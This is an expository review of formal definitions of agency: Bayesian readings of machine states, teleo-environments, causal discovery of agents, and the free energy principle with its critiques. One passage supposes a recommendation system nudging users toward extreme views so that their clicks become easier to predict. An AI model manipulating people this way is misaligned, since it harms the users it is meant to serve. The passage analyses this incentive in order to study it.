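$$V(b)=\max_a\left[\sum_z b(z)\,r(z,a)+\lambda\sum_x P(x\mid b,a)\,V(b_{a,x})\right].$$

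Here $b_{a,x}$ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after action $a$ and observation $x$, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An action that attains the maximum is optimal for $b$. The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs pass the earlier test and the output in every state is optimal for the belief assigned to that state. The machine never receives the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation. Biehl and Virgo propose to call the pair of machine and POMDP an agent, rather than the machine alone.

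The mouse now goes left in the Left state and right in the Right state, and reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1. When someone moves the cheese at every step regardless of what the mouse does, the optimal action is the one more likely to reach the cheese on the current step. The table gives five readings of this same mouse.

| Imagined world | Probability that the cheese is on the left, in Left and in Right | Do the beliefs follow Bayes' rule? | Is the output optimal? |
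|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese moves, smell 80% reliable | 0.8 and 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Cheese moves, smell 80% reliable | 0.9 and 0.1 | No | Reading already fails |
| Cheese moves, smell 20% reliable | 0.2 and 0.8 | Yes | No |
| Cheese moves but is on the right 90% of the time, smell 80% reliable | 0.31 and 0.03 | Yes | No |
| Cheese stays put, smell 80% reliable | 0.8 and 0.2 | No | Reading already fails |

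An observer could still interpret the mouse consistently as believing that the smell comes from the correct side only 20 per cent of the time, by assuming that its goal is to miss the cheese. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar ambiguity between a system's goal and its skill at planning, whereas here a change in the goal makes up for a change in the beliefs.

Biehl and Virgo prove that machines whose states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs and goals exist by building one from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) whose best policy was already known. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the POMDP is in one of its two hidden states. The machine's output switches when that number reaches 0.1188.

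The interpretation does not depend on the real environment, so the assigned beliefs can be consistent but false. Levine's thermostat has been wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, but its interpretation stays the same because nothing inside it has changed. An observer can say that it still pursues warmth but has a false belief about what its output does. The free energy principle, a neuroscience theory that also treats internal states as beliefs, instead derives the model from the system's actual environment.

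*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes a result in control theory that, under suitable assumptions, a controller that can counteract a class of outside inputs contains a model of the system that causes them. A consistent reading of a system's states as beliefs and goals does not, by itself, require the system to counteract such inputs.

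### Teleo-environments

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) considers only a system's behaviour, not its internal states. It assumes that the observer knows the system's whole policy, including how it would respond to inputs it never receives. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025).

A teleo-environment is an imagined environment with a goal built into it. At each step it receives the system's action and returns an observation. It also produces a signal, "success" or "no success", which the system doesn't receive. The attributed goal is to make success happen at least once. If $S(\pi,\varepsilon)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ achieves this in teleo-environment $\varepsilon$, the observer may attribute the beliefs and goal in $\varepsilon$ to the system whenever

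$$S(\pi,\varepsilon)\geq S(\pi',\varepsilon)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi'.$$

Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the environment as known and infers only the goal. Here the observer chooses both, which is one reason so many readings fit. Well-known theorems in decision theory recover a utility function from a person's preferences, and the functions that fit are simple transformations of one another. By contrast, the teleo-environments (environments paired with goals) that fit a single policy can be entirely different in character.

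McGregor and colleagues also find that attributed beliefs can follow a modified version of Bayes' rule. Suppose a system succeeds on its first step with probability 0.9 and enters room X; otherwise it enters room Y. It cannot tell the rooms apart. Action A brings success in X, and action B brings success in Y. Bayes' rule applied to the observations puts the system in X with probability 0.9, but B is the better choice because the system has already succeeded if it is in X, and a second success adds nothing. Choosing B raises the overall probability of success from 0.9 to 1. Under the best policy, the system therefore acts as though it had not yet succeeded.

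McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering, because the update depends on the goal as well as the evidence. They prove that if a policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, the rest of the policy after any step is optimal for the updated teleo-environment. An observer who prefers ordinary Bayes' rule can rewrite the teleo-environment so that success can occur only once, without changing any policy's probability of success.

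Limits on memory can break this result. In the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver must go straight at the first junction and turn at the second, but can't remember whether they have passed the first. Always turning and never turning both fail. Turning with probability one half succeeds a quarter of the time, the best a driver without memory can do. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this puzzle to show that the best policy under such a limit may be random, and that no attribution of beliefs and goals to that policy updates by value-laden filtering.

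Without such limits, a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic. A random policy can't be uniquely optimal because it is a mixture of other policies. Its probability of success is an average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well. For a deterministic policy, the observer can construct an environment in which it is uniquely optimal. Every observation is possible at every step, and the system has an even chance of success at each step as long as it has done exactly what the policy prescribes. After any departure, success becomes impossible. Following the policy forever succeeds with probability 1, while departing after three chances succeeds with probability 7/8.

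### The objection from the rock

The proof implies that an observer can't recognise an agent by checking whether its behaviour is optimal, because every deterministic policy is the only best way to pursue some goal. McGregor and colleagues call the result a kind of "no-go theorem". In the companion paper, they use it to question whether anyone can, even in principle, tell agents from non-agents as Orseau and colleagues tried to do. That earlier test allowed only a few goals, so the theorem doesn't refute it, but it shows why the test needed the restriction.

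A rock easily qualifies as an agent under this definition. If it has only one possible action, it has only one possible policy, and that policy is uniquely optimal in every teleo-environment. Adding a second action that the rock never takes doesn't rule it out, because its policy is still deterministic. Since the definition lets an observer treat a rock as perfectly rational, we seem to learn little about agency from it.

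McGregor and colleagues answer a similar doubt about thermostats by arguing that, even if a thermostat isn't truly an agent, it is useful to know in what sense it behaves as if it were one. The same argument applies to the rock. They also regard the abundance of readings as a strength, because it reflects Dennett's view that the intentional stance is a choice. These arguments answer the objection that the definition is false, but not the objection that it is uninformative. They acknowledge that their framework has no way to rank attributions, although Dennett held that the stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. They also doubt that it would often help to explain a real agent's actions by attributing to it the belief that it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does.

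They suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, the study of decisions under limited resources, but have only begun to explore it. One possibility is to penalise an attribution for its size, since the invented environment has to contain a full copy of the policy it explains. That would again require comparing descriptions, and the result would depend on how the observer measures simplicity.

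The approach still rules out many particular claims. If an observer models the rock as having a single internal state, the rock must have the same belief before and after every input, so it can't consistently be interpreted as learning from its inputs. The two-state mouse can't be gathering evidence about cheese that stays put, but the coin-counting machine can gather evidence about a fixed coin. An observer can discover these facts about the machines by measurement, though they depend on which internal states the observer includes. If the observer also included the rock's temperature, the rock might be interpreted as having some beliefs about the weather. Biehl and Virgo take the machine and its states as given and leave open how to identify them in the physical world.

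When several readings are consistent, Virgo and colleagues suggest that we might choose between them by looking at the wider context, such as whether a designer intended one of them or evolution selected for it. Their test does not use that history, so a mouse that learned to follow the smell and a mouse that someone built to follow it will both pass or both fail if their internal workings are now the same.

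## Agency as adaptation when the consequences of action change

Kenton and colleagues propose defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different consequences. A rock in a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

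This informal definition still relies on the words "action" and "policy". The formal version starts with variables and experiments on them, and derives the labels "decision" and "utility" from the results.

### Rules that respond to other rules

Kenton and colleagues turn an ordinary causal graph into a mechanised causal model by adding a mechanism variable for each variable's rule. In the example of the mouse on ice, the ordinary variables are the mouse's move $D$, its position afterwards $X$, and whether it gets the cheese $U$. The mechanism variable $\tilde D$ is the mouse's policy, $\tilde X$ is the probability that the mouse ends up on the side it chose (0.75), and $\tilde U$ is the probability that the cheese is on the right (0.9).

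Mechanism variables can also affect one another. The mouse's policy depends on how slippery the ice is and where the cheese tends to be, so the model needs arrows from $\tilde X$ and $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. Causal modellers usually assume that mechanism variables don't affect one another. For example, altitude affects temperature in the same way in a flat country as in a mountainous one.

These arrows seem to run backwards in time, since the mouse moves before it finds the cheese. Kenton and colleagues explain them with a program that repeatedly chooses an arm of a slot machine and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on the arm it chose in the first round and the reward it received, which depended on the machine's payout rule. If the payout rule is the same in both rounds, a modeller can leave out the events of the first round and merge the two copies of the policy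 and the two copies of the payout rule. The remaining arrow from the payout rule to the policy summarises ordinary learning from earlier rounds.

The definition concerns changes that last long enough for the mouse to learn about them. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left for a long series of trials, the mouse can learn this and change its policy, but it can't adapt to a move made for a single trial after it has finished learning. The experimenter measures the policy by watching many trials after the mouse's behaviour has settled.

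### Discovering the arrows for the mouse

The first algorithm finds arrows by experiment. To check whether $W$ directly affects $V$, the experimenter fixes all the other variables $Y$, changes $W$, and sees whether the probabilities of $V$ change. The algorithm draws an arrow from $W$ to $V$ if, for some setting $y$ and some values $w$ and $w'$,

$$P(V\mid \mathrm{do}(Y=y,W=w))\neq P(V\mid \mathrm{do}(Y=y,W=w')).$$

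It treats ordinary variables and mechanism variables alike.

Let $p$ be the probability that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and $q$ the probability that the cheese is on the right. The advantage of going right over going left, in expected utility, is

$$[pq+(1-p)(1-q)]-[p(1-q)+(1-p)q]=(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

The sign of this product determines the best move.

| $p$ | $q$ | Expected utility of right | Expected utility of left | Best move |
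|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.46 | Right |

When the experimenter lowers $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1, the mouse learns to go left, so the algorithm draws an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. Lowering $p$ to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, also makes it go left, which gives an arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$. The change has to be big enough to alter the best move. Lowering $p$ to 0.55 means the mouse gets a good deal less cheese, but it doesn't change the mouse's policy.

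### Ends and means

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it pursues only the cheese. The experimenter can detect the difference by cutting variables off from their effects, using structural interventions that replace a variable's rule with one that ignores the variable's causes. For example, the experimenter could give the mouse cheese half the time, regardless of where the mouse ends up. Both moves then have an expected utility of 0.5 however slippery the floor is. Because the mouse's position mattered only as a means to the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice.

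The cheese has no further effects to cut in this model, so the mouse's response to the cheese's location counts as a response to something it values for its own sake. But the response might have nothing to do with the effects of moving. Suppose whoever moves the cheese also turns the mouse around, and the mouse just walks forward. Its moves would then change with the cheese's location even if they had no effect on where the mouse ended up. A mouse that pursues cheese would stop adapting if its moves had no effect, because nothing it did would make a difference.

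Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ terminal if $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ after the experimenter cuts $W$ off from its effects, but stops responding after the experimenter cuts $V$ off from its effects.

The second algorithm uses the terminal arrows to label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the mouse model, the only terminal arrow goes from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$, so the move is a decision, the cheese is a utility and the position is a chance variable.

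### The theorem and its assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct diagram of agents, decisions and utilities under five assumptions. In plain words, these are:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. Its decisions and utilities form a single group, linked by the effects of the decisions on the utilities, and no such link joins it to another agent's group.
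2. Every agent knows about each change to the mechanisms and then does the best it can in every situation, given what the other agents do.
3. An agent with several equally good policies always picks among them in the same order of preference.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows point to.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

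They consider the first assumption the most restrictive, because it excludes some cases they would like to cover, and describe the others as more benign. For real systems, the assumptions about perfect decisions and unlimited experiments look at least as demanding. A mouse that goes toward the cheese only 80 per cent of the time doesn't make perfect decisions. The algorithms would probably still detect the mouse as an agent, because its probability of going right would fall from 0.8 to 0.2 when the cheese moved, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Unlimited experiments are feasible in a simulation, but outside one, an experimenter can't dictate how a firm's customers respond to prices.

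The proof uses the fourth assumption to rule out false positives, so the theorem assumes that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects. It therefore gives no reason to reject the view that a plant or a market adapts in this way without being an agent.

### What the method changes in practice

The algorithms find no agent in the simplest application, where altitude affects temperature and temperature affects snowfall. The experimenter can change either relationship without altering the other, so no arrows connect the mechanism variables and the result is an ordinary causal graph.

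Recommendation systems are a harder case. Such a system may nudge its users toward extreme views because that makes their clicks easier to predict. Earlier work on AI incentives proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In the decision diagram for this design, the recommended content still affects the user's later opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the reward, so the system seems to have no incentive to change them.

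Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the user model came from. If engineers fitted it to past users' clicks, a change in how people react to recommended content would change the model's predictions, and the system would learn a different policy. The mechanised model shows this as a chain of arrows from the rule for users' later opinions to the rule for the reward, and then to the policy. If the engineers obtained the predictions in some other way, the chain may be missing, but the decision diagram looks the same. They conclude that such diagrams are reliable for analysing incentives only when no mechanism except a decision's responds to other mechanisms.

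They also say that the chain can be interpreted as the system influencing its users in a goal-directed way. This is less certain. By their account, a system that tries to influence something must adapt to changes in how it can do so, but a system might also adapt to users' reactions just because it has learned what they now like to click on.

The algorithms have also been applied to actor-critic systems, which are reinforcement learning programs with two parts. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. Suppose the critic has learned that one action leads to a reward of 3 and another to a reward of 5, so the actor takes the second. If an experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions, the critic revises its predictions and the actor switches to the first. But if the experimenter also holds the critic's predictions fixed,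 the actor keeps taking the second action. The actor therefore responds to the world only through the critic. The algorithms identify both the actor and the critic as agents. The actor's utility is the predicted reward $Y$ for the action it takes, and the critic's utility is $-(R-Y)^2$, where $R$ is the actual reward.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had raised this kind of system as a problem for incentive analysis. In a reasonable-looking diagram, only the critic is an agent, which implies that the program isn't trying to influence the world or its reward, though intuitively it is trying to influence both. The algorithms rule out that diagram, but the correct one doesn't solve the problem by itself, because neither of its two agents has the actual reward as its utility. A model that includes only the action, the resulting state and the reward has a single agent, which pursues the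 reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate at different levels of detail, but they don't give a general rule for moving between them.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, provide such a rule. They ask whether a simple model and a detailed model agree about every experiment that both can describe. Let $i$ be an intervention on the mechanisms of the detailed model and $\omega(i)$ its translation into the simple one, and let $\tau$ translate the values of the detailed variables $V$ into those of the simple variables $V^*$. The simple model is a valid abstraction if

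$$P_{\text{detailed},\,i}(\tau(V))=P_{\text{simple},\,\omega(i)}(V^*)$$

for every such $i$. They prove that the single-agent description of a one-step actor-critic system satisfies this condition and that its agent maximises the actual reward. The number of agents can therefore differ between two correct models of the same program.

### Two kinds of agent the algorithm misses

Kenton and colleagues describe two cases that break their first assumption. In one, a human and a robot share a utility. The human knows their own preferences, and the robot has to infer them from the human's actions. Terminal arrows run from the shared utility to both their decisions, so the algorithm treats them as one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake and hope to fix it, perhaps by looking at what each party remembers of its earlier decisions.

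The same mistake can merge two agents with opposite goals. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine one agent that wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another that wants as few as possible. If the model has one variable for the number of bicycles, both agents adapt to the rule that determines it, and Kenton and colleagues' algorithm would combine them into one agent. Giving each agent a separate utility variable would keep them apart, but each of those variables would logically determine the other, which Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to avoid. Jørgensen and colleagues instead define a utility as a function of the variables in the model, so two agents can attach opposite values to the same number of bicycles.

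The other failure occurs when a decision affects its agent's utility only through reputation. Suppose a brewer chooses the quality of the beer, and a drinker decides how much to buy before tasting it. On any given day, the quality affects only the drinker's enjoyment, because the drinker has already paid. But the brewer's usual policy affects how much the drinker usually buys, and therefore the brewer's income. The algorithm finds no path from the decision to the utility among the ordinary variables, so it labels the quality and the income as chance variables and fails to identify the brewer as an agent. The theorem's assumptions exclude brewers who plan around their reputation. This is the more serious of the two failures because many human agents plan this way.

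### Thermostats, frozen policies and their makers

Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat isn't an agent because it doesn't adapt when a cooler replaces the heater. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they say that a reinforcement learning policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but the training process is.

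Whether a policy adapts depends on when the consequences of its actions change. Reversing a game's controls after training leaves the frozen policy as it was, but reversing them before training would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues take this to show that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them.

This definition explains well why thermostats divide opinion, but it also applies very widely. Ryan Carey, commenting on Kenton and colleagues' online summary of the paper, asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. By the same reasoning, a rock that a plumber chose to fit a pipe belongs to an agent, while an identical rock that fell in does not. That seems right for the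 rock, but for the reflex it means that the agent is a process lasting millions of years, which is an odd answer to a question about a spinal reflex.

The definition also groups very different frozen policies together as non-agents. One policy might always go left because the cheese was always on the left during training. Another might go wherever it sees the cheese. If the cheese starts to appear on the right, the second policy will go right because its fixed rule is to go toward visible cheese, although this looks like adaptation. It would keep choosing moves toward the cheese even if its moves had no effect on its position, and it would go the wrong way if someone reversed the controls. Most people would probably still find the second policy more like an agent than the first.

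A policy with frozen parameters may still be able to learn within a single task. If it keeps a record of its recent moves and their results, it may detect that the controls are reversed and start to compensate. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) doesn't count thermostats as agents because they can't adapt to changed outcomes. It distinguishes several kinds of adaptation. Contextual adaptation means changing behaviour in response to past interactions or inferred conditions. Parametric adaptation means updating the rule that links states to actions, as when a robot hand compensates for a finger that has become less responsive. Reflective adaptation means reasoning about how to update that rule.

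Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, whether a system that adapts only contextually is an agent depends on what counts as its policy. If the policy maps the system's whole history to its next action, the policy is fixed and the system is not an agent. If the policy maps only what the system currently sees to its next action, it changes during the task and the system may be an agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) instead distinguishes systems that carry out a policy from systems that generate one while running. It describes a continuum from fixed procedures, through policies with adjustable parameters and then planners, to systems that generate policies without a set limit. On that view, a network whose parameters never change could still be near the agentic end, because its parameters need not determine in advance which course of action it will construct.

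### Costs, variables and degrees

The algorithm can require many experiments. A single difference is enough to establish an arrow, but to rule one out, the algorithm must try every setting of all the other variables. A model with twenty variables has 380 ordered pairs to check. Even if each variable had only two values, each pair would leave $2^{18}$, or 262,144, settings of the rest. The experimenter must also give the system time to learn after changing a mechanism. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods exist, but these usually need further assumptions.

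Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, present the algorithms as a precise experimental process that can help to assess whether a system contains an agent. In the online discussion, Everitt argued that the main value of such an experiment is that it makes the concept of an agent clearer, which it can do if someone could run it in principle, even if nobody can in practice. The applications support him, since the recommender and actor-critic results come from reasoning about what the experiments would show. But this means that the method has mostly improved diagrams of systems that people already understood, and has done much less to find agents in unfamiliar ones.

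Carey's main objection was that the method works well only after someone has divided the variables into ordinary variables and mechanisms, and that physical systems don't come with this division. Everitt answered that repeated trials provide a natural one. In the slot machine example, whatever happens within a round is an ordinary variable, and whatever stays the same within rounds but can change between them is a mechanism. This answer is convincing for laboratory mice and programs in training, but less helpful for a person who changes a lifelong policy after reading one letter. The algorithms also have to be given the ordinary variables, and the modeller's choice of variables can change which ones count as decisions.

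Whether the method finds an agent in a pattern, such as a glider in the Game of Life, can depend on the level of description. Every cell in the game follows the same fixed rule, so no cell adapts, and at the level of cells the method would not find an agent in any pattern, however complicated. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial if its policy differs between at least two situations, which excludes a system that counts as rational only because its utility function is constant. They prove that if none of the parts of a supposed agent adapts, then the whole is not a non-trivial agent under a coarser description either, provided that this description keeps all the detail about what the supposed agent observes and that every intervention on the description corresponds to one on the parts.

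People consist of particles whose laws never change, so a person can adapt only in a description that breaks one of the conditions. The obvious way to break one is to leave out some detail of what the person has perceived and remembered, so that a fixed response to that detail appears as a change of policy.

The last objection is that the algorithms give only a yes-or-no verdict. A system that changes its policy slightly in one unusual situation gets the same label as one that adapts to almost anything. Abel and colleagues say an observer has to choose which changes in behaviour count as meaningful adaptation, but the algorithms settle this in advance by counting any difference in probability. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, interpret agency as goal-directedness, which their MEG measure treats as a matter of degree.

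Jørgensen and colleagues obtain degrees in another way, by measuring how well a model with an agent in it predicts the effects of interventions. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen gains from their own country's pollution up to a point but suffers from the world's total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with the utility function

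$$U_c=A_cq_c-B_cq_c^2-D_cQ^2,$$

where $q_c$ is the country's pollution, $Q$ is the world's, and $A_c$, $B_c$ and $D_c$ describe the country's preferences. A neural network learned how changes in the citizens' preferences translate into changes in the country's. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before the change.

| Voting method | Error when countries are agents | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
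|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, which charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Countries that use either of the first two methods behave very much like single agents in this simulation. The comparison somewhat favours Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, because the model assumes that the interventions leave the ratio of $D_c$ to $B_c$ unchanged, which the researchers knew to be true only for that method. The poor result for the random citizen is harder to interpret, because no single prediction can match an outcome that depends on a lottery. Some of the error would remain even if the country had perfectly stable preferences.

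## The boundary as a statistical screen between inside and outside

Each definition so far assumes that someone has already separated the system from its surroundings. The best-known attempt to derive that separation from statistics uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside and the outside statistically independent. The standard example is a cell membrane. If events outside a cell can affect its interior only through the membrane, someone who knows the full state of the membrane learns nothing more about the interior by also looking outside.

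### How a blanket screens off information

Let $y$ stand for the outside, $b$ for the boundary and $x$ for the inside. The boundary is a Markov blanket if

$$p(y,x\mid b)=p(y\mid b)\,p(x\mid b),\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad I(y;x\mid b)=0.$$

The second equation means that the inside and the outside share no information for someone who already knows the boundary.

Suppose a nutrient is present outside a cell half the time. A receptor on the membrane is on when the nutrient is present and off when it is absent, with one exception in ten. The inside of the cell is active when the receptor is on and inactive when it is off, again with one exception in ten. The inside then matches the outside 82 per cent of the time, so it carries 0.32 bits of information about the nutrient. The table gives the probabilities for an observer who can see that the receptor is on.

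| | Inside active | Inside inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrient present | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Nutrient absent | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

When the receptor is on, the inside is active with probability 0.9 whether or not the nutrient is present, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The two are also independent when the receptor is off. Knowing the receptor's state therefore reduces the mutual information between the nutrient and the inside from 0.32 bits to zero.

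The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for reasoning with causal graphs. In a graph without loops, a variable's blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket needs these other causes because two unrelated causes become related once their common effect is known. For example, a fire or a faulty battery might set off an alarm. Once the alarm sounds, learning that the battery is faulty makes a fire less likely, so the alarm alone doesn't screen off the fire from the battery.

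### From a blanket to apparent inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, turned this tool into a theory of living things, the free energy principle. He divided the blanket into sensory states $s$, which carry the influence of the outside inward, and active states $a$, which carry the influence of the inside outward. Each group changes according to its own rule $f$ plus random noise $\omega$:

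$$\frac{dy}{dt}=f_y(y,s,a)+\omega_y,\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}=f_s(y,s,a)+\omega_s,$$

$$\frac{da}{dt}=f_a(s,a,x)+\omega_a,\qquad \frac{dx}{dt}=f_x(s,a,x)+\omega_x.$$

The inside $x$ doesn't appear in the rules for the outside or the sensory states, and the outside $y$ doesn't appear in the rules for the inside or the active states.

Friston then assumed that, in the long run, the system spends a stable fraction of its time in each state. Noise keeps pushing the system away from the states it usually occupies, so its own dynamics must keep bringing it back. The outside partly determines which states those are, but the inside and the active states never respond to the outside directly. They therefore change as if they had information about what is happening beyond the blanket.

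To make this precise, Friston let each inside state $x$ encode a belief $q(y\mid x)$ about the outside and defined the free energy

$$F(s,a,x)=-\log p(s,a,x)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid s,a,x)\big].$$

The first term is the surprise, which is large when the system is in an unusual state. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoded belief is from the correct probabilities, and is zero only when they agree. Friston claimed that the inside and the active states always move in ways that reduce $F$, and that the divergence is zero. If so, the inside appears to infer the outside, and the active states appear to keep the system in its usual condition. In the cell example, the inside would have to represent a probability of 0.9 that the nutrient is present whenever the receptor is on.

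He expected this to apply to almost every real-world system that settles down in this way, because when forces act only over short distances, whatever lies between two distant things forms a blanket.

### The primordial soup

Friston illustrated the argument with a simulated "primordial soup" of 128 subsystems, which he likened to large molecules. Each had a position, a velocity and three chemical states that varied chaotically. Subsystems within a distance of one affected each other's chemistry. They repelled each other strongly at close range, but attracted each other if their chemical states were similar. A pull toward the centre kept the soup together. Friston also prevented a randomly chosen third of the subsystems from affecting the chemistry of the rest.

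To find a blanket, he recorded which subsystems had interacted during the last 256 of 2,048 simulated seconds. If the matrix $A$ lists these links, then

$$B=A+A^{\mathsf T}+A^{\mathsf T}A$$

links each subsystem to its effects, its causes and the other causes of its effects. He used the main eigenvector of $B$ to rank the subsystems by how strongly they belonged to the most interconnected cluster. The top eight became the inside, and the other subsystems that $B$ linked to them became the blanket.

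The blanket surrounded the eight internal subsystems, and its active part supported its sensory part, much as a cytoskeleton supports a cell membrane. This result is less striking than it looks, because Friston chose the number eight himself and, when forces are short-range, anything that interacts with a tight cluster must be near it.

He next tested whether the chemistry of the inside predicted the movement of the 82 external subsystems. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time. Five of the subsystems were more predictable than any in the reversed data. Friston gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.00052, but on his assumptions that is the probability of six or more such results. The probability of five or more is about 0.003. Either figure suggests that the inside and the outside were related. But the test didn't check whether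 knowing the blanket removed that relation, as the definition of a blanket requires.

In the last experiment, Friston stopped the active, sensory or internal subsystems from influencing their neighbours' chemistry. Each time, the cluster fell apart within 512 seconds, although it survived when he left it alone. It therefore needed its own chemical activity to hold together. This is the paper's strongest evidence of something lifelike, and it doesn't depend on the claim about inference.

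### Gaps in the derivation

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that papers on the principle had used two definitions of a blanket, neither of which implies the other. One requires that the inside and the outside never influence each other directly, as in Friston's four equations. The other requires that they be statistically independent at any given moment, given the blanket's state at that moment.

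The inside and the outside can stay correlated even when the membrane's present state is known, because influences run in loops. The membrane's earlier states affected both sides, and its present state doesn't fully record them. Biehl and colleagues give an example with one variable in each of the four groups, in which every influence that Friston's equations allow between groups has a strength of −2/3. From their figures, the correlation between inside and outside is still about 0.15 once the sensory and active states are known. In another example, the inside and the outside influence each other directly, but the effects happen to cancel and leave them independent given the blanket.

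Biehl and colleagues also found that the claim about free energy is false as stated. A belief of the required kind need not exist, even for systems that satisfy both definitions. Where one does exist, its divergence from the correct probabilities need not be zero. Friston argued that the divergence must be zero because its slope is zero, which would put it at its minimum. But the slope is zero for every inside and active state, which shows only that the divergence does not vary with those states. In one of Biehl and colleagues' examples, the belief can be as far from the correct probabilities as one likes.

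Later versions of the principle attach the belief to the most likely inside state for a given blanket state, instead of to the actual inside state. Biehl and colleagues regard this as a different proposal, which their counterexamples don't refute, but they doubt that the inside can then be said to hold the belief. The cell example shows why. When the receptor is on, the inside is most likely active, so the belief of 0.9 is attached to "active", even in the one case in ten when the inside is inactive. The inside also carries less information about the nutrient than the receptor does (0.32 bits compared with 0.53).

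Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how many systems meet the principle's conditions. They studied the simplest suitable case, in which each variable drifts back toward its average, weakly influences the others and is disturbed by noise. If $C_{ys}$ is the strength with which sensory states affect the outside, and so on, and the noise has unit strength, the dependence that the blanket fails to remove is approximately

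$$-\tfrac14\left(C_{ys}C_{xs}^{\mathsf T}+C_{ya}C_{xa}^{\mathsf T}\right).$$

The correlation that remains between inside and outside, given the blanket, is generally not zero when the same part of the blanket affects both sides. If all the connection strengths are 0.1, this correlation is only about 0.005. Weakly connected systems therefore come close to having a blanket, but exact blankets are rare.

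A second condition of the derivation is that solenoidal flow stays within each of the four groups. Solenoidal flow is the part of a system's motion that circulates among equally probable states, as a walker might circle a hill without climbing. Aguilera and colleagues found that this condition requires the influences between groups to be symmetric, so that the outside affects the senses exactly as the senses affect the outside, but in living things these influences are usually asymmetric.

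Even when both conditions hold, the principle may describe little of what a system does. Aguilera and colleagues point out that the argument confuses an average rate of change with the rate of change of an average. For example, a room at 20 degrees may be warming up or cooling down, so the average rate of change at 20 degrees could be zero although the temperature is always changing. In their simulations, the path predicted from average rates soon diverged from the system's actual path, even with very little noise.

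### What the defenders conceded

Some proponents had already weakened the claim before this critique, saying that systems behave as if they infer, but only on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that organisms on average maximise the number of genes they pass on, which tells us little about what any one organism will do.

In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) accept that cutting direct influences between inside and outside doesn't guarantee a blanket. They work out when it does for systems whose long-run states follow a bell curve. One sufficient condition is that no solenoidal flow links different groups of variables, which is close to the condition that Aguilera and colleagues consider unrealistic. They answer that in a large system with local interactions, most of the terms that could prevent a blanket are zero, but they leave open whether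 real systems are like this.

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, calls the critics' derivations largely correct and concedes that the version of the principle about states at a single moment is unsuitable for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version about whole paths through time will restore the principle. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, say the critique improved understanding of the theory, but they dispute its account of surprise and free energy.

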